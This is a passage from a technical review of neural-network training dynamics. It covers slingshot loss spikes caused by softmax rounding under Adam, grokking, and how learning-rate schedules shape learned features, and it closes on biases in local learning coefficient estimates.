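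On the division task, smaller values of δ, the small constant in Adam's denominator, gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. At δ = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network had not generalised after 500,000 steps.

### Vanishing gradients as a cause

When gradients vanish late in training, Adam's effective step can grow as large as η/δ, which is 100,000 for η = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸. Thilak and colleagues analysed a simplified optimizer that divides each gradient by its own size plus δ. This optimizer is guaranteed to converge in a quadratic bowl if the curvature is below 2δ/η. With the same η, that bound is 0.00002 at δ = 10⁻⁸ and 0.02 at δ = 10⁻⁵, which fits the finding that a larger δ prevents slingshots.

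However, these networks minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, and this loss flattens as it falls. Once the network is confident, cross-entropy is approximately e^(−w). The gradient and curvature of e^(−w) both have size e^(−w), so the ratio of curvature to gradient size is always 1, far below Adam's stability limit of 38,000 at η = 0.001. Vanishing gradients therefore don't make Adam unstable on this loss, although they do in the bowl ½θ², which suggests that slingshots require more than vanishing gradients.

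### Rounding errors in the softmax

That ingredient appears to be rounding. A classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum. If the correct class's score is more than about 16 above all the others, the other exponentials are so small that 32-bit arithmetic drops them from the sum. The computed loss and the gradient for the correct class's score are then exactly zero, but the wrong classes still have tiny gradients.

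Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this "softmax collapse" and showed that it can prevent grokking. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse set in, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic. With the smallest training set, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. Replacing the exponentials with StableMax, a function that grows more slowly, produced grokking without weight decay. They left open whether collapse also causes slingshots.

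There was already some evidence that it does. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had induced slingshots in a one-layer transformer by calculating the loss less precisely. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, then worked out a mechanism:

1. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for all the class scores add up to zero, so the average of the last layer's weight vectors stays constant.
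2. After collapse, the correct class's gradient is missing and the sum is q, the total probability of the wrong classes. The average weight vector starts to drift in the direction opposite to the average feature vector.
3. This drift pushes the features further in their own direction, which speeds up the drift. With K classes, both averages eventually grow by a factor of about 1 + ηq/√K per step.
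4. Examples near the decision boundary move fastest. Some fall back below the threshold of 16, and their correct-class gradients suddenly return.
5. Adam's v is tiny by then, so the returning gradients cause large updates and the loss spikes.

With q = 10⁻⁷, K = 97 and η = 0.001, doubling would take about 70 billion steps. At Adam's largest effective step size of 100,000, it would take about 700 steps. Rounding therefore causes the drift, and vanishing gradients make it fast enough to matter by shrinking Adam's divisor.

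Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical update at the spike is about 0.0004, which matches what they observed. Just before the spike, the observed value was about 0.00001. The update at the spike is still smaller than the learning rate of 0.001, but it is disruptive because very many weights move by that amount at once.

### How well the rounding explanation holds up

The best evidence comes from changing the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues removed the spikes by calculating only the loss in 64-bit precision, with the weights still in 32-bit, and also by forcing the score gradients to sum to zero. Another experiment switched from Adam to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000 after the loss reached zero. A spike came at about the same time as under Adam, but training then diverged and did not recover. Adam's adaptation is therefore needed for the recovery, and so for the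 repeating cycle, but not for the first spike.

Rounding can also turn very small numbers into zero, which *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) treats as a separate kind of softmax collapse. Liu and colleagues prevented this kind by limiting the gap between scores to 100, just below the point where it occurs, but the spikes remained.

They also argue that slingshots are not an edge-of-stability effect, because sharpness goes to zero as cross-entropy does. That argument alone is weak, since Adam's stability depends on sharpness divided by √v, and √v shrinks too. A more convincing, direct test used a narrow network with spikes both early and late in training, and 64-bit arithmetic removed only the late ones. The early ones occurred while sharpness was still high, as expected at the edge of stability.

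Liu and colleagues found slingshots more often at smaller learning rates, which is unexpected because the growth factor and the largest effective step both increase with η. They suggest that small steps lead to sharper minima, but this is hard to reconcile with their argument that curvature vanishes late in training.

Slingshots can also occur without a softmax. The LessWrong post *the slingshot helps with learning* reports them in small networks trained with hinge loss, which is exactly zero once every answer is correct by a fixed margin. After the loss reaches zero, AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square fade while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, until some answers no longer meet the margin. The gradient then returns, and the first step is about √10, or 3.2, times the learning rate. The post reports failing to reproduce slingshots with plain Adam or without weight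 decay, contrary to the results of Thilak and colleagues, so the name probably covers more than one kind of instability.

Visible slingshots are less likely in ordinary training with small batches. Liu and colleagues trained an image classifier on batches of 256. After a million steps, about half of the examples had collapsed, but the others kept Adam's averages up and prevented a spike. In a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had exactly zero loss. Calculating the loss more precisely in this model made the scores grow faster, not slower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to uneven word frequencies.

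### Do slingshots cause grokking?

Thilak and colleagues write that grokking without explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, happens "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots, but they don't report how often a slingshot raised test accuracy. Liu and colleagues saw test accuracy on modular division jump at each spike, reaching 100% after 500,000 steps.

The LessWrong post reports a more systematic comparison, using 100 networks trained to find which three of 40 input bits determine the answer. Over intervals with a slingshot, the median logarithm of the ratio of final to initial test loss was −0.438, compared with −0.039 over intervals without one. If these are natural logarithms, test loss fell by 35% and 4%, respectively. But random jumps of the same size in the weights gave a median of −0.369, or a fall of 31%, and the difference from slingshots was not statistically significant.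 Most of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights a long way, regardless of direction.

A larger δ prevents slingshots, but it also shrinks all of Adam's steps once the gradients are tiny. Prieto and colleagues found that a large δ could stop grokking even before softmax collapse. Slingshots and grokking could therefore disappear together without one causing the other, which weakens the experiments with δ as evidence of a causal link.

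Grokking doesn't require slingshots. Many of the one-layer transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay grokked without them. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) describes grokking without Adam or a softmax, in a network trained on addition modulo 23 with squared error, weight decay and full-batch gradient descent without momentum. The network's held-out accuracy first reached 90% at step 8,300.

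Prieto and colleagues even removed the delay before generalization. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, which doesn't change its answers. They removed the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, because that part is mainly responsible for the scaling. A transformer trained this way with SGD and no weight decay reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction within 400 steps.

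In a larger set of arithmetic experiments by Thilak and colleagues, some runs had slingshots without grokking. In some of their image classifiers, test accuracy was highest before the first slingshot.

Slingshots are neither necessary nor sufficient for grokking. They probably help in one setting, when training uses Adam and cross-entropy in 32-bit precision without weight decay. Softmax collapse stalls learning there, and a loss spike restores the lost gradients. Switching to 64-bit precision can't isolate this benefit because it removes or delays the stall as well as the spike.

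### The change of algorithm inside the network

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that their main network had learned for addition modulo 113. It represents each number as an angle on each of several circles, adds the angles and converts the result back into a number. Each circle corresponds to a frequency, and the network used only five of the 56 possible ones.

This let them track the algorithm as it formed, before it affected test accuracy. They removed the five frequencies from the network's output and measured how much the training loss rose. They also kept only those frequencies and measured how well the network did. The network memorised its training data in the first 1,400 passes. It then gradually built the new algorithm until about pass 9,400, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden drop in test loss came only afterwards, as weight decay removed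 what was left of the memorised solution.

Their two-layer transformers had pronounced slingshots, but the first of these measures still changed fairly smoothly before grokking, and the networks learned the same kind of algorithm. Prieto and colleagues found a similarly small set of frequencies in a network that grokked with StableMax and no weight decay. This is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on slingshots, although the StableMax result comes from only a brief check of the output weights.

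In a run with slingshots, the optimizer and rounding errors cause the rapid norm growth and the loss spike, and determine when the spike occurs. The lasting improvement on new data reflects a change in what the network computes. A slingshot may trigger part of that change or make it visible, but we can't infer from the loss spike when the new algorithm began to form.

### Estimates of λ across a slingshot

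*the slingshot helps with learning* also estimated λ during training. It tended to fall after a slingshot, and in the example shown, test loss fell with it. When that run was repeated from the same seed with AdamW's state reset before each slingshot, the spikes were weaker, and both λ and test loss ended higher. A reset doesn't directly change the weights, so this suggests the slingshot helped the network reach a simpler solution. But this is a single example, and resets also disturb training in other ways.

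If the change in λ is real, it is in the opposite direction to the change in the polygon autoencoder's staircases, where λ rose as training loss fell. Here both solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, so the free energy formula favours the one with the lower λ for that dataset. The network would then have been in the less probable region until the optimizer moved it out. But the weights also grow during a slingshot, and a change in their scale could shift the estimate of λ even if λ stayed the same.

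Lakkapragada also estimated λ before and after grokking, but did not compare runs with and without slingshots. That comparison would help show whether λ falls because of the new algorithm or because of the spike.

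## When the learning rate changes what the network learns

Cutting the learning rate can lower the loss just by removing noise, but it can also let a network learn something it couldn't learn before. A transition that depends on the schedule can therefore reflect a real change in what the network learns. The clearest evidence comes from artificial data containing two kinds of pattern, where researchers can check which one the network has learned.

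### Two patterns and the order of learning

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) constructed a two-class task. Each input has two parts of d numbers each, and either part can be empty.

The first part contains a linear pattern, which is easy to fit because a flat boundary separates the two classes. But the gap between the classes is narrow and the data are noisy in all d dimensions, so a network needs many examples to find a boundary that works on new data.

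The second part holds a cluster pattern, which points in one of three very similar directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ. The middle direction belongs to one class and the outer two to the other, so no flat boundary can separate the classes. This makes the pattern harder to fit, but because there are only three directions to learn, a network needs few examples to classify new ones correctly.

In a simplified version, 20% of the training examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the cluster pattern and 60% both. A network that starts at a high learning rate first learns the linear pattern, from the 80% of examples that contain it, and learns the cluster pattern only after the rate falls. To recognise the cluster pattern's middle direction, hidden units must switch on for some directions and off for others, and noise at the high rate disrupts this arrangement.

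A network trained at a low learning rate from the start learns the cluster pattern first. It then classifies the mixed examples correctly, so they produce almost no gradient, and only 20% of the data remain useful for learning the linear pattern.

Li, Wei and Ma proved this for a two-layer ReLU network with random noise added to every gradient. A network trained at a low rate throughout has a test error at least proportional to the share of examples that contain only the linear pattern. Starting at a high rate and then lowering it reduces this error by a factor of about √(N/d), ignoring constants and logarithms, where N is the number of training examples. If N = 100d, that factor is ten. Both runs end at the same low learning rate with a low training loss, so a different noise floor can't explain the gap in test error.

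They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 images by adding a small patch that also revealed the class. About 20% of the training images had no patch, 16% had only a patch and 64% had both. The network learned the patch almost immediately at a low learning rate, but with a high initial rate it did so only after the rate fell at the 30th pass through the data. The low-rate network reached 70% accuracy on images without a patch, compared with about 83% when it trained on the full unmodified dataset.

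A third network trained at the low rate with noise added before its activation functions. It too learned the patch only after this noise decreased, which suggests that noise, rather than step size, had delayed learning the patch.

### Complex patterns after decay

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an image network trained on ten classes of artificial data. Half of the examples contained simple patterns, ten per class, and half contained complex ones, a hundred per class. The network learned the simple patterns quickly. When the learning rate fell, most of the gain in accuracy came from the complex patterns.

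A constant low learning rate worked about as well as decay until 10% noisy data was added. The low-rate network then memorised the noise and did worse on the complex patterns than the network with decay. Since both runs ended at a low rate, this result suggests that the networks had learned different things.

The jump in accuracy when the learning rate decays is less conclusive. You et al. argue that if decay only helped the network settle into a minimum, a run without decay should sometimes reach the same accuracy by chance, but this is unlikely in a large network. With 1,000 equally noisy directions, the excess loss typically varies by only about 4.5% around its average, so it almost never comes close to zero. Complex patterns may also need more precise weights, so noise could hide some that the network had already learned. The river-valley account similarly explains the improvement on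 uncertain tokens during decay.

They also trained a network on ImageNet, cutting the learning rate twice, and tested its features on other datasets. For each point gained on ImageNet, accuracy on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, rose by 0.37 points after the first cut and 0.33 after the second. The corresponding figures for sketches were 0.02 and −0.06. The later gains were therefore more specific to ImageNet, but this doesn't prove that they came from more complex patterns.

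### What later work revised

Li, Wei and Ma thought that the effect required a loss with more than one minimum. *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gave a counterexample with two parameters and three training examples. If two of the three examples happen to concern the first parameter, the training loss is ⅔a² + ⅓b² and the loss on new data is ½a² + ½b², where a and b are the parameters' distances from their correct values.

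A very low learning rate reduces a faster than b. If training stops at a small training loss ε, nearly all the remaining error is in b, and the test loss is about 1.5ε. At a learning rate of 1.5, a flips sign at each step without shrinking, while b goes to zero in one step. If the rate then falls and training stops at the same ε, the remaining error is in a, and the test loss is about 0.75ε. The two trained models make different predictions even though the loss has only one minimum and the gradient has no noise. The difference disappears if both runs continue to zero loss.

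High learning rates also may not always favour easy patterns. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained image networks at many constant rates and then lowered the rate. Only a narrow range of initial rates, just above the highest rate at which training still converged, gave consistently good results. Networks that started in this range reached the same basin even when their final rates differed. On artificial data with 16 equally useful features, they relied strongly on a few features and still did after the rate fell, while networks that started at lower rates relied weakly on all 16. On CIFAR-10, networks that started in the best range favoured medium-scale image detail over background colour and coarse shapes. This suggests that high rates can favour a more complex feature if it is more useful.

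Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In one of their datasets, each image shows a dim digit, the correct answer, and a bright digit that matches it in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained at high learning rates relied more on the dim digit. So there is good evidence that the learning rate affects which features a network uses, but no general rule that high rates favour the simplest ones.

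The change can also come before the loss visibly drops. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) describes a small linear model whose training loss stayed near 0.03 at a high learning rate while the number of non-zero weights kept falling. The longer this phase lasted before the rate decayed, the lower the test loss. Networks trained with a step schedule in *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) became sparse at the high rate and generalised only after the rate was cut.

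### Learning rate and sample size in single-index models

In a single-index model, the label depends on only one direction in the input:

y = σ(x·θ) + noise

Here x consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers, θ is an unknown direction and σ is a fixed function. The difficulty of finding θ depends on σ, which one can write as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials. Those of degree one, two and three are t, t² − 1 and t³ − 3t. The information exponent of σ is the lowest degree above zero that has a non-zero weight. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that one can get by first applying a function to the label, such as squaring it.

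A random starting direction overlaps with θ by only about 1/√d. When SGD uses each example once, the average pull towards θ is proportional to this overlap raised to the power p − 1, where p is the information exponent. If p is at least 2, finding θ takes about d^(p−1) examples.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) showed that some variants of SGD can perform better if a learning rate is high enough. One variant updates the output weight on each example with learning rate η, then immediately uses the new value to update the hidden weights. This adds a term proportional to ηy² to the hidden-weight update, as if the network also learned from the squared label.

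For example, σ(t) = t³ − 3t has an information exponent of 3, and squaring the label lowers it to 2. The original label pulls with a strength of about 1/d and the squared label with about η/√d, so the squared label dominates when the learning rate η is above 1/√d. The network needs about d² examples below this threshold and about d/η² above it. For d = 10,000, the threshold is 0.01, and the network needs 100 million examples at or below it, a million at η = 0.1 and 10,000 at η = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Cubing the label would lower the exponent to 1, the generative exponent, but exponents of 1 and 2 both require about d examples.

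Tsiolis and colleagues call this threshold a phase transition, but it separates runs at different constant learning rates rather than marking an event within one run. Plain SGD that uses each example once has no such threshold. The network learns the same θ on either side of the threshold, but when training is limited to a million examples, the learning rate can determine whether it learns θ at all.

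### Language models, where the data often change too

Language-model developers often change the training data just as the learning rate starts to fall. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports dropping lower-quality web text at that point and adding large amounts of code, mathematics and instruction data. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 24.1 to 67.5 over the final phase. That phase combined learning-rate decay, new data and averaging of three runs, so the rise can't be credited to decay alone.

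*MiniLingua* (2025) attributes a sharp drop in loss during decay to better data. But the learning rate fell to zero over the same steps, and the resulting drop in update noise would have reduced the loss even with the old data.

Some experiments vary only the schedule. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* compared four peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.0012, each followed by decay to zero. Higher peak rates left the loss higher before the decay, but the loss then fell further during the decay by about the same amount. Average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks were between 62.5 and 64.1, so a larger drop didn't mean the model had learned much more. That is what one would expect if the extra drop came from noise.

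Other experiments vary only the data. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started two decay runs from the same checkpoint and added 7% instruction data to one of them. The run with instruction data scored 51.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 43.8 for the other run, and 28.9 on GSM8K, compared with 12.8. In *KletterMix* (2026), replacing 20% of the data during decay with German text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on German tests by 4.5 points.

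The schedule and the data also interact. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested cosine and WSD schedules with and without more high-quality data in the last tenth of training. The extra data helped under WSD but slightly lowered the score under cosine, perhaps because the cosine run's learning rate was already too low for the model to adapt. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) also found that the best point in training for high-quality data depends on the schedule. Under step decay, it can be well before the end. So we can't always separate the schedule's contribution to an improvement from the data's.

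A model can also become easier to disrupt during decay. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM, a small language model. Forgetting increased suddenly from the point where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Sharpness also rose there, and the paper attributes the increased forgetting to it. Sharpness can rise without a new solution or a change in λ.

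### Noise-only, schedule-induced and schedule-independent changes

These results suggest three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | What happens | Effect of another schedule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-only | The solution stays the same, but noise around it changes | Moves or removes the apparent stage | A lower noise floor in a one-parameter bowl |
| Schedule-induced | The schedule causes a move to another solution | Can prevent the move or lead elsewhere | The cluster pattern learned after decay |
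| Schedule-independent | The network reaches the new solution under any workable schedule | Changes only the timing | Probably the modular-addition algorithm, which formed with and without slingshots |

Only a noise-only change is an artifact, because it produces a stage boundary without a new solution. A schedule-induced change is real, because the network has learned something different, as it can after a catapult, even if the schedule explains why.

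Calling a change schedule-independent requires trying several schedules. Li, Zhang and colleagues saw their model's MMLU score rise from about 26 to 33 between 1 and 1.2 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate and the same data mixture. No scheduled change triggered the rise, but a different constant rate might have prevented it. Qu and Liu found a learning rate at which induction heads, which had seemed to form reliably, appeared only with warmup.

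Even a stage boundary that recurs across many setups may not involve a new solution. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found that the loss of language models abruptly starts falling more slowly early in training, across different model sizes and training setups. Worse predictions on some tokens then increasingly offset improvements on others. This explains the slowdown, but the conflict between tokens could arise while the network moves along a single valley of the loss landscape.

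A change caused by the learning-rate schedule doesn't show that the Bayesian posterior has a matching transition. In Li, Wei and Ma's task, the two schedules lead to different solutions on the same data. The posterior is the same for both runs, so it can't favour different solutions in different runs. Lowering the learning rate also leaves the free energies unchanged, unless the learning rate acts as a temperature.

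In Nakkiran's example, learning-rate decay changes the predictions of a run stopped at a given loss. But the model is regular, with a single minimum and λ = 1, so its posterior cannot shift from one region to another. Other models may have a matching Bayesian transition, but one has to check for it separately by comparing free energies.

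## How the schedule and the optimizer bias estimates of the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient, λ, exactly for an ordinary neural network, so researchers estimate it by randomly varying the weights near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises. The rise depends on how far the checkpoint is from a minimum and how sharply the loss curves around it, and the learning rate affects both. The estimate can therefore change during training while λ stays the same. When the learning rate falls, the estimate tends to rise, which looks like a move to a more complex solution.

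### The estimator and its sampler

Lau and colleagues estimate λ at a checkpoint w* as

λ̂ = nβ · [average of Lₙ(w) under local sampling − Lₙ(w*)]

The sampling distribution is a posterior with an extra term that keeps w near the checkpoint:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²)

The localisation strength γ sets how tightly the sampling stays near w*. With β set to 1/log n, nβ is 21.7 for 100 examples and about 4,620 for 50,000. The estimator comes from the formula for the mean loss within one region of a posterior, L + λ/(nβ), where L is the loss at the region's minimum. Subtracting L and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. The estimator uses Lₙ(w*) as L, which works only if w* is a minimum, because otherwise Lₙ(w*) is too large.

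To draw the samples, they use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added random noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)·[nβg(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε·ξₜ

Here g is the gradient on a small batch, ε is the sampler's step size and ξₜ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The chain starts at the checkpoint. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discard the first 90% of the chain, during which the weights are still spreading out, and average the loss over the rest.

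They consider ε the most important setting. If it is too small, the weights don't spread far enough in the available steps and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the chain diverges. As a check, they recommend computing how often an exact sampler would accept the same steps, and aiming for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. They advise raising ε when acceptance is below this range, but larger steps normally lower acceptance, so the printed advice appears to be reversed.

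### The estimate for one quadratic direction

Take one parameter with loss ½hw² and a checkpoint at distance δ from the minimum. The sampling distribution is then a bell curve with mean γδ/(nβh + γ) and variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average loss is ½h times the sum of the variance and the squared mean. Subtracting the checkpoint's loss, ½hδ², and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½·nβh/(nβh + γ) − nβ·½hδ²·[1 − (γ/(nβh + γ))²]

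If the checkpoint is at the minimum, δ is zero and only the first term remains, which is close to the true value of ½ when γ is much smaller than nβh. If the checkpoint is elsewhere, the second term lowers the estimate because the loss falls as the sampler moves towards the minimum.

### How the noise floor lowers the estimate

At a constant learning rate, the average of ½hδ² is the noise floor, which is 0.0025 for η = 0.01 and h = s² = 1. With nβ = 21.7 and a very small γ, the estimate therefore falls below 0.5 by 0.0025 × 21.7, or about 0.054. Decaying the learning rate to zero slowly enough raises the estimate to 0.5, even though the minimum, the curvature and λ are unchanged.

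The effect is larger at higher learning rates:

| Learning rate | Noise floor | Shortfall in the estimate | Average estimate (true λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0263 | 0.57 | −0.07 |
| 0.05 | 0.0128 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 thus lowers the loss and raises the estimate from −0.07 to 0.45. This would look like one step of the opposing staircases that Chen and colleagues found, although theirs appeared at a constant learning rate.

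This illustrative calculation assumes a quadratic loss, constant gradient noise, a γ much smaller than nβh and a sampler that has reached equilibrium. The estimates are averages over many possible checkpoints, and with a single parameter, estimates from individual checkpoints would vary widely.

The shortfall can also be understood in terms of temperature. In the idealised case where SGD behaves like a posterior, its nβ is 2/(ηs²), or 200 at η = 0.01. The sampler's nβ is 21.7, which is 11% of 200, and the estimate is too low by the same fraction. If the two values of nβ were equal, the sampler would spread the weights only as widely as SGD already had, so the loss would not rise on average and the estimate would be zero whatever the true λ.

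For a loss with many directions, the estimate falls short by nβ times the checkpoint's total excess loss, as long as the sampler can remove that excess. In the fit by Tissue and colleagues, a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowered a language model's loss by 0.047 over 1,000 steps. If that drop came entirely from reduced noise, the estimate would rise by about 1 at nβ = 21.7 and by about 217 at nβ = 4,620. How much such a rise matters depends on λ, which can be in the hundreds or more in a large network.

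Stronger localisation doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the second term of the formula by the first gives the shortfall as a fraction of the estimate at the minimum:

δ²nβh · (nβh + 2γ)/(nβh + γ)

This fraction doubles as γ goes from zero to very large values. A large γ keeps the sampler from reaching the minimum, but it reduces the useful part of the estimate even more. It is better to move the checkpoint closer to the minimum before sampling, for instance by briefly training a copy at a lower learning rate.

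### How curvature changes the estimate

Even at an exact minimum, the estimate depends on curvature unless γ is small enough. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 1, a direction with h = 1 contributes 0.478 and one with h = 0.01 contributes 0.089, although λ is ½ in both cases. A direction contributes close to ½ only if its curvature is well above γ/(nβ). *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the same formula, summed over all directions.

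Cullen and colleagues estimated λ for one trained network with many different sampler settings. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, and the logarithm of the estimate changed roughly linearly with γ. They concluded that estimates should be compared only when they use the same settings. But using the same settings isn't enough to compare checkpoints during training, because the curvature can change between them.

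A short chain has a similar effect. If the sampler starts at the minimum and γ is negligible, a direction's contribution after t steps is about

½·[1 − exp(−εnβht)]

Flat directions therefore take longer to count. A large ε causes the opposite error. For a long chain on a quadratic loss, the contribution is

½/(1 − εnβh/4)

The error from the sampler's finite step size grows with the curvature h and diverges when h reaches 4/(εnβ). This is the sampler's own stability limit, equal to the usual gradient descent limit of 2/η with a learning rate of η = εnβ/2.

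All three errors make the estimate rise with curvature. Sharpness often rises when the training learning rate decays, as Belloni et al. and Kalra et al. saw in several networks. A decay can therefore raise the estimate both by bringing the checkpoint closer to the minimum and by letting the curvature grow.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues studied how training settings affect estimates of the local learning coefficient, λ, for a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They trained it using SGD without momentum for 30,000 steps at constant learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and estimated λ every 1,000 steps. Higher learning rates gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They found the same pattern when they reduced the batch size from 1,024 to 16 and when they increased the momentum coefficient from 0 to 0.9. They repeated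 each run with five random seeds.

They interpret these settings as implicit regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions that isn't written into the loss. But a higher learning rate, a smaller batch and stronger momentum also raise the noise floor. The resulting displacement from the minimum would lower the estimates in the same order, even if every run had found a solution with the same λ.

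The training loss is good evidence against this explanation for the later part of the runs. It reached almost zero in most of them, and cross-entropy can't be negative, so the excess loss can't be larger than the training loss. With 50,000 training images and nβ ≈ 4,620, a training loss of 0.001 allows a shortfall of at most 4.6. For comparison, the estimates for a network that Lau and colleagues trained on handwritten digits were around 1,000. A network that fits every example also has little gradient noise left to displace it. Earlier in training, the shortfall could be much larger, up to 462 at a loss of 0.1.

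Curvature is a more plausible alternative explanation. The sampler ran for 3,000 steps with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1, and the estimate used only the last 300. By the short-chain formula, a direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.46 to the estimate, one with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.12, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.01. The estimate would therefore fall if a higher learning rate led to a flatter region with the same λ. Large steps can move training to a flatter region, as in a catapult.

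The learning-rate runs had also progressed by different amounts after 30,000 steps, with an accumulated learning rate of 150 in the slowest run and 6,000 in the fastest. Cross-entropy becomes flatter as a network's predictions become more confident, so the faster runs could have had lower curvature just because they had progressed further. This can't explain the batch-size result, because those runs all had a learning rate of 0.01 and the same number of steps. But they differed in passes through the data, with 32 at a batch size of 16 and 2,048 at a batch size of 1,024.

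Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings for every run within each comparison and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand. They state that these estimates were too rare to change the curves. Removing negative values would tend to hide displacement bias, because it raises the average most in the noisiest runs.

A further experiment added an explicit penalty on large weights, and stronger penalties gave lower estimates. The source of bias is clearer here, because the sampler used the loss without the penalty. Training with the penalty stops where the loss and the penalty balance, which is not a minimum of the loss alone. The sampler can then lower the loss by letting the weights grow, which lowers the estimate, and a stronger penalty usually leaves more room for this. So this experiment doesn't independently support the idea that λ falls.

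The ResNet18 runs show that training settings affect the estimate in a consistent way, and displacement probably isn't the main cause of this effect late in training. But the runs don't show whether the networks became more degenerate or only flatter.

### Checkpoints far from a minimum

During a rapid drop in the loss, a checkpoint may not be near any minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calls the result at such a point a finite-scale response rather than an estimate of λ. On a pure slope with gradient g, it is

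λ̂ = −(nβ)²|g|²/γ

The quadratic formula also reduces to this when the curvature is very small. The floor of the earlier river valley had a slope of 0.01. With γ = 1, that slope contributes −0.047 at nβ = 21.7 and −4.7 at nβ = 217, so even a gentle slope can matter when nβ is large.

At a saddle, some directions have negative curvature. If γ is greater than nβ|h|, the first term of the formula still applies to these directions but is negative. For example, it is −0.5 when nβh = −0.5 and γ = 1. With weaker localisation, the chain moves downhill until the loss curves up again, and the estimate can be far below zero. The estimate can therefore dip and then rise when a run leaves a plateau through a saddle, even if λ is no higher at the next solution than at the last one.

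Chains can also escape from a true minimum to a region with lower loss. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ to prevent this, but each change can stop the sampler from exploring the local geometry. They generally recommend a γ between 1 and 10.

In very large models, the sampler may leave the region around the checkpoint. When Ji and colleagues tried documented sampler settings on the billion-parameter language model Pythia-1B, the weights moved by several times their own size. The average loss during sampling was 10.56, compared with 1.38 at the checkpoint. Guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8, so the sampled networks predicted little better than chance. Localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions determined the samples almost entirely, leaving the loss little influence.

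Cai estimates the coefficient as the variance of the loss during sampling multiplied by (nβ)², which avoids subtracting the checkpoint's loss. For a quadratic direction with a small γ, this gives ½ even if the checkpoint is away from the minimum. A slope still biases the result, but upwards by (nβ)²|g|²/γ. Batch noise also adds to the variance, so Cai evaluates the loss on several batches at the same weights and subtracts the variance due to noise.

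With this correction, the measure fell until the middle of training and then rose in five small classifiers of handwritten digits, whereas the uncorrected measure fell between epochs 40 and 100 in every run. At epoch 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance. Whether such a curve has a turning point can therefore depend on how one handles measurement noise.

### Making the checkpoint an exact minimum

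Another solution is to change the loss instead of the checkpoint. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) does this for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinearity between them. When training starts from small weights, the effective rank of the product of these matrices (the number of independent patterns it passes on strongly) increases one step at a time. On the plateaus between these steps, the weights are near saddles of the training loss.

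Furman and Lau replaced the correct outputs with the network's own outputs when they sampled. The checkpoint then has zero loss and zero gradient, which removes displacement bias. The estimate rose each time the training loss dropped. Ji and colleagues similarly measured how far the predictions moved from those of the checkpoint.

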